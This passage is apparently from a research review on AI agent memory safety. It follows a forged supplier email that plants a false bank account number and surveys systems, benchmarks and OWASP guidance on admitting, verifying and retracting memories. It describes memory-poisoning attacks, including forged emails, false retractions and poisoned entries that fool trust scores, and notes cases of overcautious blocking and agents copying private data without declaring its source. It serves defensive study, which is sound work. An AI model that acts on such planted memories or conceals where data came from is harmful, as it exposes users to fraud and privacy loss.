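| Action-safe | The claim can support an action outside the system, such as a payment |

MemTX can also quarantine a claim that fails a check, mark a claim as superseded when a better one replaces it, or revoke a claim that proves wrong.

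With each claim, the system stores the source's authority, the writer's confidence, the period for which the claim holds, and links to the claims it came from. When an agent tries to commit a draft, the software runs four checks in order:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. User input, system input and highly trusted tools reach 0.9.
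2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the claim holds.
3. **Conflict.** If the store has another value for the same fact and period, the source with more authority wins. If two sources have equal authority, the software quarantines the new claim for the user to review. A draft fails whatever its authority if someone committed a rival value after the transaction began.
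4. **Dependencies.** The draft must not depend, even indirectly, on a claim that is awaiting revocation.

Claims that pass become committed. They become action-safe only in the highest of four risk tiers, which is for tasks with effects outside the system. The system's configuration sets the tier, so a misled agent can't lower it.

Suppose the email about 9920 arrives and the agent drafts the new number with a confidence of 0.95. The draft passes the evidence check despite the email's low authority, because 0.95 exceeds 0.6. It also passes the validity check, but it fails the conflict check because 4471 came from the supplier register, which ranks above email. A week later the finance manager phones the supplier and enters 9920. If the manager ranks above the register, 9920 replaces 4471, and in a top-tier transaction it becomes action-safe. If they rank equally, 9920 goes into quarantine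 until the user reviews it.

A new supplier has much less protection. With no account on file, there is no competing value, so a forged email could pass all four checks on the agent's confidence alone and become action-safe. The attacker wrote the text on which that confidence is based, so the 0.6 threshold offers little protection. When the researchers removed the evidence check, which applies this threshold, from a scripted version of the system, task success didn't change and the number of conflict comparisons rose from 117 to 130 on the main test set.

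MemTX also has a gate in front of irreversible tools, such as refunds and outgoing email. The gate blocks calls while a draft is pending, so an agent has to commit its plan before acting on it. In the top tier, the gate also requires at least one action-safe claim to be in view, but the claim need not be related to the action. An action-safe note about remittance slips would satisfy the gate when the agent tried to send a payment to a number it had just read in an email.

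If a committed claim proves wrong, the software follows the links to everything derived from it. It revokes the beliefs that depended on the claim and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from other sources. It also logs each resulting action, either as one to undo or as a "leaked" effect that cannot be undone, such as a payment to a thief. Li and colleagues used a program to explore 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found none in which a committed claim still rested on a revoked one. The guarantee covers only links that the system recorded.

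### Results on five models

To test MemTX, Li and colleagues wrote 90 cases, of which 60 were traps and 30 were ordinary tasks that an overcautious system would block. A harder set of 56 cases combined several kinds of error. The researchers compared MemTX with five published systems that they rebuilt, and with versions of three of those systems that each had one MemTX feature added. The table gives the share of cases that each model completed correctly.

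| Model | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best alternative | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the result on the main set is a statistical tie. In a separate test with 24 simulated refunds, MemTX caused no harmful refunds on any model, while the alternatives caused harm in 12.5 to 50 per cent of episodes. The cases were designed around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so the margins are weak evidence of how often it would help in ordinary use. The conflict check, the cascading repair and the rule that a derived claim inherits its parents' access restrictions each contributed about 11 percentage points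 on the main set.

These runs used only the lower tiers, where the gate doesn't require an action-safe claim. When the researchers forced every transaction into the top tier before any claims had matured, each model failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 harder cases. With a mature store, the four stronger models failed at most one more. Strict staging therefore causes the most failures when a company first installs it, because nobody has confirmed any claims yet.

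MemTX failed on two families of cases. In one, the agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every model failed all of these cases, with MemTX and with every alternative. MemTX can block the copy if the agent declares where the content came from, but GPT-5.5 declared no source, so the software had no link to follow. "Supplier's new account ends 9920" could enter memory in the same way, as the agent's own note, unless the software itself records the link to the email.

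The other family of cases involves retries. Suppose the manager commits 9920 while the agent is working from an old copy of the register that contains 4471. When the agent tries to write 4471, the software rejects the draft as late. The agent then retries in a new transaction that began after the manager's change, so the draft no longer counts as late and the software compares authority instead. If the register outranks the manager, the software accepts the old number. On three of the five models, no system caught the stale values in these cases. Judging lateness by the date of the original observation, instead of the start of the transaction, should fix this problem.

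### Admission by score

MemTX takes the writer's confidence as given, but a system can also have a model score each candidate memory. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, do this for lessons that an agent draws from its own tasks. A verifier model rates the finished task from 1 to 5 on completion, consistency with the evidence, valid execution and how well the lesson would generalise. The software rescales each rating $v_j$ to run from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

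$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{v_j - 1}{4}$$

The system calculates a lesson's reward as the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the verifier gives each one. A lesson becomes active only if this reward is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence measure, based on how stable and consistent the verifier's judgements are, is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects the lesson, keeps it as provisional or stores it as a warning about what to avoid.

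An average can hide a serious weakness. A lesson rated highest on three criteria and lowest on evidence scores 0.75, which clears the reward threshold, so only the confidence test could stop it.

MemGuard keeps the scores with the lesson and uses them later to rank search results, settle conflicts and decide what to archive. It beat the best earlier system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to keeping the scores, because a version that used them only as an entry filter did worse. Keeping the scores did account for most of the gain on the terminal tasks, but on the web benchmark WebArena, the filter alone supplied most of it for three of the four models. Of 60 lessons that the verifier wrongly accepted, the later stages stopped 38 from becoming active.

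The verifier has only the evidence available to the agent, such as test output and confirmation messages. If the agent paid a thief and the bank confirmed the transfer, the task would look like a success.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a trust score from 0 to 1 that falls as a memory ages. The score reflects a model's assessment of the agent's output, with adjustments for unsafe code and known attack phrases. They sent the system 101 poisoned queries, using the same model as agent and judge in each run. With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 entries and rejected them all, including harmless ones, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned.

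Adjusting the threshold would not have helped Gemini. Every rejected entry scored 0.40 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so any cut-off between those values would have accepted the same entries. Decay doesn't help either, because a poisoned entry and a genuine one of the same age both start at 1.0 and their scores fall at the same rate.

### More evidence and more checks

A verifier's decision also depends on which passages it is given. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that software had written from long conversations. Each memory cited its source passages, but in nearly half the cases those passages weren't enough to support it. Adding as many as 12 passages from earlier in the conversation supplied the missing support for about 60 per cent of those memories.

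Three models then decided which of 391 memories to admit, first with only the cited passages and then with the wider history. In the table, "under-cited" memories are valid ones whose support lay partly outside their citations.

| Model | Under-cited memories admitted: citations only | With wider history | Unsupported memories admitted: citations only | With wider history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.1% | 93.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
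| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 95.5% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 89.7% |

With the wider history, every model accepted valid memories that it would otherwise have rejected, but Gemma and Llama also accepted more unsupported ones. A likely reason is that related facts make a false combination look plausible. Suppose one email says that the supplier is changing banks and an unrelated document mentions an account ending in 9920. A summary might combine them into "the supplier has moved to 9920", and a verifier would find support for each half. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao replaced such related facts with irrelevant passages, and acceptance of the false combinations fell from 65–88 per cent to 0–10 per cent.

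Asking the verifier to check more details made it reject more valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and added four details to check, all true. The share admitted barely changed on Qwen, from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent, but it fell from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent on Llama and from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent on Gemma. Designers can't assume that a longer checklist is safer, so they need to measure how many valid memories it rejects.

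Even a perfect verifier of this kind would accept the forged account number, because it tests whether a memory follows from the agent's history, and the history contains an email giving 9920.

### Promotion rules in deployed products

Copilot keeps every fact about a code base tentative and never promotes it, because the agent checks the cited code before each use. GitHub chose this approach because such facts are hard to discover but easy to verify. To test it, the company planted false facts that cited irrelevant or missing code, and the agents found and corrected the errors in every case. An attacker who cited code that seemed to support a false claim would be harder to catch. In a trial, developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 per cent when it didn't.

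When GitHub (2026) released the feature as a public preview in January, every memory expired after 28 days. Under the current rule, only unused memories expire, so a fact that keeps passing its check can last indefinitely.

OpenClaw's rule is closer to staged promotion. According to its *Memory* documentation, a note must by default score at least 0.75, be recalled at least three times and be found by at least three different queries before it moves into the permanent file. The default maximum age is 30 days. The score and the counts all measure use, so a correct account number that the agent looks up once a month might never qualify, while a wrong one that comes up in three conversations could. OpenClaw also excludes notes labeled as untrusted, which does more than the score to keep out a forged email. To limit the damage from a bad rewrite, it saves the previous version of the file and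 rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries.

Security guidance has begun to cover the same problem. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) in its top ten risks for agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the core issue as untrusted input that an agent carries forward. Its example is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco researchers found in Claude Code that could let a routine developer workflow lead to a lasting prompt injection. *OWASP ASI06*, a page by PointGuard AI, which sells such defences, recommends checking what agents write to memory, scoring its origin, letting unverified entries decay and having people review high-risk recalls.

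The signals in these systems measure quite different things:

| Signal | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The cited code still supports the fact | Copilot | Evidence |
| A verifier's rating of a finished task | MemGuard | Evidence, if the agent can see the true outcome |
| The source's authority | MemTX | Origin and permission |
| A model's confidence in the text | MemTX and the trust score | Opinion, which an attacker's wording can influence |
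| Recalls, different queries and recency | OpenClaw | Use |
| A restart of the 28-day timer | Copilot | Use, combined with evidence when there is code to check |

The measures of use are suitable for deciding which notes to keep close at hand, but a rule that permits payments should ignore them.

### Why no single threshold fits every action

A promotion rule gives a claim one status for every action, but the earlier threshold for relying on a claim depends on what is at stake in each one. That threshold can also be written with the gain from acting, $G$, in place of the cost of withholding. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, $L$ is the loss if it is false and doing nothing is worth zero, acting pays when

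$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Suppose a payment has $G = 10$ and $L = 1000$, and the agent is 95 per cent confident of the account number. The threshold is $1000/1010$, or about 99 per cent, so the agent shouldn't pay yet. The expected value of paying is

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5.$$

Now suppose that a perfect check costs 2. If the number is right, the agent pays and gains 10. If it is wrong, the agent doesn't pay and loses nothing more than the cost of the check:

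$$0.95 \times 10 - 2 = 7.5$$

A check like this is worth running when it uses resources worth less than both $(1-p)L$, the expected loss it prevents, and $pG$, the expected gain the agent would give up by refusing.

Real checks are sometimes wrong, so the table uses a check that costs 2 and gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The memory is the same, with $p = 0.95$ and $G = 10$.

| Loss if the claim is false | Act now | Check first | Refuse | Best choice |
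|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 0 | Act |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 6.9 | 0 | Check |
| 50,000 | −2,490.5 | −17.6 | 0 | Refuse |

In the last row, the gain of only 10 is too small to justify the risk that remains even after a check confirms the number. If holding back the $50,000 invoice would cost $250, as in the earlier example, then $G$ is 250 and checking first is worth about 208, so the company should make the call.

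### Choosing checks by what they can change

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the possible loss grows, an agent's best choice for the same memory can move through these three options, depending on the cost and reliability of the check. In the paper's example, a user gave a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent can send routine printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

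Their system, AMV-Guard, applies this logic before each action that has outside consequences:

1. It lists the facts that the action depends on, using a language model and the rules of the tool.
2. It estimates the probability that each one is wrong from features such as its age, source and consistency with other memories.
3. It calculates how much each available check would improve the expected outcome after paying for the check.
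4. It runs the most valuable check, updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation.
5. When no remaining check is worth its cost, it allows the action or refuses it. If a check has shown that a required fact is probably false, it sends the action back to the agent to plan again.

The third step depends on the fact that a check is useful only if it could change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. A phone call doesn't change whether 9920 is the right number, so the call alone doesn't make a payment to it any safer on average. It helps only because the agent will refuse to pay if the supplier gives a different number.

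Sometimes two checks are useful only as a pair, since neither result alone would change the decision. AMV-Guard therefore considers two checks in sequence when no single check seems worthwhile. In one development test, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17 to 100 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools. In many cases, they changed the simulated world after the agent had stored its memories, without telling the agent, so that some memories were no longer accurate. AMV-Static has the same information as AMV-Guard but doesn't reconsider which checks to run after each result.

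| Method | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| AMV-Static | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Checking everything still let through many harmful actions, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard can refuse the action in those cases. It cost a third less than the static version and allowed more actions. The rate of harm from all causes was still 7 per cent, because the gate doesn't correct an agent that misunderstands the task.

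The results were weaker in a test that transferred only the decision rule to AppWorld, a different simulated environment. AMV-Guard cut the cost of checks by 21 per cent compared with the static version, but 7.9 per cent of cases still ended in a harmful action. The agent completed 28 per cent of tasks, compared with 35.5 per cent when it always acted.

AMV-Guard can't check a fact that it fails to list, and someone has to specify how bad each kind of error would be. It also relies on its estimate of how likely a memory is to be wrong. The hidden changes in the tests mostly imitate facts going out of date. A forger who made 9920 look 99.9 per cent certain could cause the system to skip a call as not worthwhile, so a payment to a new account should require confirmation whatever the estimate.

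Deciding one action at a time can also lead an agent to skip a check that would be worthwhile overall. Suppose the agent pays a supplier $30 a month and is 95 per cent sure it has the right account. The expected loss on each payment is $1.50, so a $2 check never seems worthwhile. But over a year, the expected loss is $18 if nobody notices the error, and a single $2 check at the start would prevent it. The loss $L$ in the formula should therefore include every payment that is likely to rely on the same memory before anyone checks it again.

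## Withdrawing trust and repairing what depended on it

Sometimes an agent learns that a claim is false only after it has started using it. Suppose the supplier phones to say that a criminal controlled its mailbox for a week in March, and the email about 9920 arrived that week. By then the agent has copied the number into a payee record, mentioned it in a summary and scheduled a payment. Deleting the note about the email leaves all three in place. Retraction therefore has to cover both the claim and whatever the agent derived from it.

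### What a deletion leaves behind

Ding and colleagues found that the usual methods of forgetting change one copy of a record, while summaries made from it survive. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) measures the consequences for private information. The software deletes a source record, and the test then checks whether the agent can rebuild the information, save it again and recall it in a later session. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) gives the benchmark's results for a Qwen model:

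| What the software did | Rebuilt | Saved again | Recalled later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the source record | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
| Also blocked the exact text from being saved | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Deleted everything with a recorded link to the source | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recorded links don't lead to every trace of a fact, because other conversations may imply it too. In *MemCut* (2026), the software deleted the message that disclosed a fact and everything derived from that message, but the fact could still be recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the time. In the supplier's case, a second forged email praising the "new bank" would have no link to the one that gave the number.

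Current products are bad at forgetting, even when the user asks them directly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something and keep the rest. No system fully carried out more than 1.5 per cent of them.

### Truth maintenance

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records its reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief when the reasons fail. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how it works. A claim is "in" (believed) while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. Each justification lists other claims that must be in and, sometimes, claims that must be out. For example, "the supplier uses 4471" might be in as long as "the supplier has changed banks" is out. A claim that is out has no justification that currently holds, but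 it may still be true.

Doyle's system also rules out circular support. An agent's payee record might cite last month's payment as evidence, while the payment log cites the payee record. If the program checked only that every claim had some support, it would keep both records even after the email was lost.

De Kleer objected that such systems can explore only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The alternative is to label each claim with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. If $L(n)$ is the label of claim $n$, and $A$ is the set of assumptions the program currently accepts, then

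$$n \text{ holds} \iff \text{some } S \in L(n) \text{ satisfies } S \subseteq A.$$

The program keeps only the smallest sets of assumptions and discards any that lead to a contradiction. It can then keep both 4471 and 9920, each with the assumptions it needs. The drawback is extra work when the user wants only one answer.

In this system, an assumption is a decision to treat something as true. Here the company assumed that the email was genuine, so a retraction withdraws that assumption but keeps the record that the email arrived.

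### What falls and what stands

Let $E$ be the assumption that the email is genuine, and $I$ the assumption that the invoice is correct. The payee record (account 9920) depends on $E$. The plan to pay the invoice into account 9920 depends on the payee record and the invoice, so it needs both $E$ and $I$.

When the company withdraws $E$, the payee record and the plan lose their support, and only the invoice $I$ remains. The company therefore still owes the money and needs a new plan.

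Now suppose that before the retraction, the bank had independently confirmed that 9920 belongs to the supplier. Let $B$ be the assumption that this confirmation is sound. It gives the payee record a second justification:

| Claim | Label without the bank | After the retraction | Label with the bank | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee record: 9920 | $\{E\}$ | Falls | $\{E\}, \{B\}$ | Stands |
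| Plan to pay 9920 | $\{E, I\}$ | Falls | $\{E, I\}, \{B, I\}$ | Stands |
| The invoice is due | $\{I\}$ | Stands | $\{I\}$ | Stands |

The change of account was real in this case. The criminal's access to the mailbox doesn't mean that every email sent that week was false. The finance manager must still approve the payment.

But the confirmation has to be independent. If an employee called a "bank" on a phone number from the email, the confirmation would depend on both $E$ and $B$. The program would drop the set $\{E, B\}$ as redundant because it contains $\{E\}$, and the payee record would lose its support when the email was no longer trusted.

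*Stashbird* (2026) uses a simpler version of this idea. For each relation in its memory graph, it lists the episodes supporting it, such as conversations. When it deletes an episode, it removes only the relations that have no other support, and it withdraws affected summaries until it can rewrite them. But it counts episodes without checking whether they are independent, so a forwarded copy of the email in another episode could keep 9920 in the graph.

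### Dependence between ordinary notes

Doyle's and de Kleer's programs receive their justifications from another program. An agent's notes are ordinary sentences, and something has to establish which depend on which. *PACMI* avoids this problem by starting with a graph whose links people have already annotated. A language model then decides how new evidence relates to each memory, for example whether it updates it, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. When the evidence updates a memory, fixed rules carry the effect along the links:

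| State | Which memories get it |
|---|---|
| Superseded | Those the new evidence directly replaces |
| Needs verification | Those that an affected memory supported |
| Historical only | Those that used an affected memory, such as an earlier decision |
| Active | All the others |

In the paper's example, the agent learns that a hotel is sold out. The old memory about the hotel becomes superseded, a claim based on it needs verification, and a decision based on that claim becomes historical only. A similar-sounding memory that doesn't depend on the old one stays active.

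On 300 questions about 100 constructed cases, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. The whole gain came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97 per cent and the alternative 71. Much of the gain depended on a separate step that checks each question for outdated assumptions. Without this step, PACMI's overall accuracy fell from 99 to 83 per cent. Turning off the spread of invalidation raised errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. A larger store might show a bigger effect. PACMI also made 400 extra model calls, compared with 100 for the best alternative.

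The published rules include no check for surviving support. Even with the bank's confirmation, the payee record would drop to "needs verification" and the payment plan to "historical only". The test couldn't reveal this weakness because every case contained a single chain of dependence.

*TRACE* (2026) tries to infer dependence from the text. It first proposes many pairs of statements that might conflict, then has a verifier check whether the later statement makes it wrong to treat the earlier one as current. Talking about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination may invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. TRACE also checks the later statement separately before using it, so proof that 4471 had closed wouldn't count as proof that 9920 was correct.

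### When the model sees the claim and its retraction

A simpler design keeps the claim in context, adds a note withdrawing it, and leaves the model to work out the consequences. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this design on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if none has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and the model chooses B because B has priority. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again, with the whole conversation still in context. B is still correct because it has the highest score. Half of the cases work this way. In the other half, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

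They also adapted three existing tests, one on tracking changing situations (bAbI) and two on logic (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy. The first figure in each pair is for when the model answered directly, and the second is for when it wrote a short explanation before answering.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
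| Priority | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the ten models were worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. When the answer should have stayed the same, telling them to review the remaining evidence improved results by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Training on each task improved results by 32 to 53 points, but training on the priority task improved the others by only 2 to 6. Larger commercial models may do better, and results varied widely among the ten. On the priority task, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91 per cent of the answers it should have kept, while Qwen3-14B kept 17 per cent.

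An agent that holds both the email and its retraction in context could therefore abandon 9920 even if the bank has confirmed it, or keep using it even if nothing supports it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports attacks that still succeeded after someone added a correction as text.

It is safer for software to work out which claims still have support and give the model only those when it prepares a payment. The history can stay in the store for questions about the past, though the way it is shown to the agent can affect the answers. In tests for *Ground Truth First* (2026), 79 of 81 answers about past values were correct when a current note mentioned the old value in a sentence, compared with 72 when old and new values appeared as separate dated entries.

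### How much to remove

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair a poisoned memory without losing harmless ones. In one example, close to the supplier's case, a vendor's PDF contains payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent saves them without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account.

The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. They asked each poisoned agent to repair its memory, without telling it which entry was false. On average, the agents removed the false content in 86.3 per cent of cases but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent. The next table shows the range of this combined result across three models.

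| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0-Graph | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM produced both the best and the worst result, so a company can't judge repair by the memory system alone. Each case ran only once, and losing a single required memory counted as a failure. That standard is strict but reasonable here, because an agent that deleted everything about the supplier would lose 4471 along with 9920.

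If a repair removes too little, the error can come back. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several repairs on 150 cases in which the faulty memories had already been identified. Their method follows recorded links from each faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that could influence the final answer. "Error returned" in the table is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the researchers repeated the last request.

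| Repair | Answer corrected | Error returned | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model choose the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

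Rerunning more steps made the repair last but took four times as many model calls. For a $50,000 payment, that is a small price.

The support check is also too lenient for payments. It keeps a plan if one unaffected source supports any part of it, so a plan to pay 9920 on the 30th could be kept because the invoice supports the date. The method found trusted support for 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined and quarantined none, so the experiment shows little about how well the method removes bad summaries.

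*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes software that first withdraws everything that depends on the faulty memory, then restores only the items that pass a check. For the supplier, it would suspend every record and plan that uses 9920, then restore those that the bank's confirmation supports. The initial suspension can be broad because it deletes nothing, so the software doesn't have to choose the right scope immediately.

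### What repair cannot undo

If the agent has already paid 9920, correcting its memory doesn't recover the money. MemTX can only log such a payment as leaked. Li and colleagues point out that MemTX classes each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, so it can't represent a refund that becomes final when it settles. A company that discovers a fraudulent transfer should call its bank before correcting the agent's memory.

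Rerunning a corrected plan can trigger another payment. Wang and colleagues' method repeats an action with outside effects only if the tool can be reset or the action can be compensated for. Without this restriction, the agent might send another $50,000, this time to 4471. The company may well owe that money, but a person should decide when to send it.

The repair must keep the record of the mistaken payment. "We paid $50,000 into 9920" is still true, and the company needs it to trace the money. The retraction should remove only the inference that 9920 belongs to the supplier.

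### When a retracted claim returns

Whether a retracted claim should face a higher bar depends on why the company withdrew it. If the company withdrew it only because a criminal had access to the mailbox, the agent has lost its support for 9920 but has no evidence against the number, so a new, independent report of 9920 can face the ordinary test. Park and colleagues also distinguish withdrawing a statement from asserting its opposite.

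If the supplier says it has never had an account ending 9920, the agent has strong evidence against the claim. Suppose the odds, earlier 1 to 4, fall to 1 to 999. Reaching 200 to 1 then takes nine independent reports instead of five, if each report is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Because the evidence already raises the number of reports needed, an extra penalty for every retracted claim would only hurt honest suppliers, such as one that returns to a bank it used before.

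To apply this rule, the store must keep the retracted claim and the reason for its withdrawal where ordinary searches can't reach them. If the software erases both, 9920 will look like a new number the next time a forger sends it. The AfterDeleteBench results show that matching the exact text isn't enough either. When a claim is reinstated, the agent should recheck its old payment plans instead of restoring them automatically. Automatic restoration is the risk with AGM contraction's Recovery postulate.

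Private information needs a different rule, because the user may want it removed even if it is true. In *LEDGER* (2026), a fact the user has asked the system to forget can return to memory only if the user states it again.

### False retractions

An attacker can also use a retraction to erase a true memory. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) lists overwriting correct memories as one form of manipulation. For example, a forger might write "Account 4471 is closed" without giving a new number. If the agent deletes 4471, a later email giving the account number as 9920 won't conflict with anything in memory.

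Dependency links make this attack more powerful. If an agent accepted a false message that the supplier register was unreliable, it could withdraw every payee record that depended on the register. The more memories depend on a claim, the more authority a source should need to retract it.

*LEDGER* accepts an update only from a source at least as trusted as the source of the current value. Like MemTX's conflict check, this rule would stop an email from removing an account number that came from the register. But genuine warnings also arrive by email, so the agent shouldn't ignore them. It could mark 4471 as tentative, hold the payment and ask someone to phone the supplier. On the earlier figures, a false alarm would then cost about $250 instead of $50,000. To stop an attacker from holding up payments indefinitely, the agent shouldn't pause again for the same warning from the same source once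 somebody has checked it.

True memories can also disappear by accident. In one case from *Ground Truth First*, the software filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a record of a passing cold. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to recover from a premature update or deletion.

The software also needs a way to restore the old value. *MoM* (2026) tested this with 140 cases in which a mistaken update changed an object's location and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. A store that kept old versions and could restore them recovered the right location every time, while one that overwrote them never did. Graphiti kept the original location but had no operation to make it current again, so it also failed every time. The same problem arises if the finance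 manager writes "the email about the new bank was a forgery", which doesn't mention 4471. The software has to find the old account number and check that the register still supports it before the agent pays.
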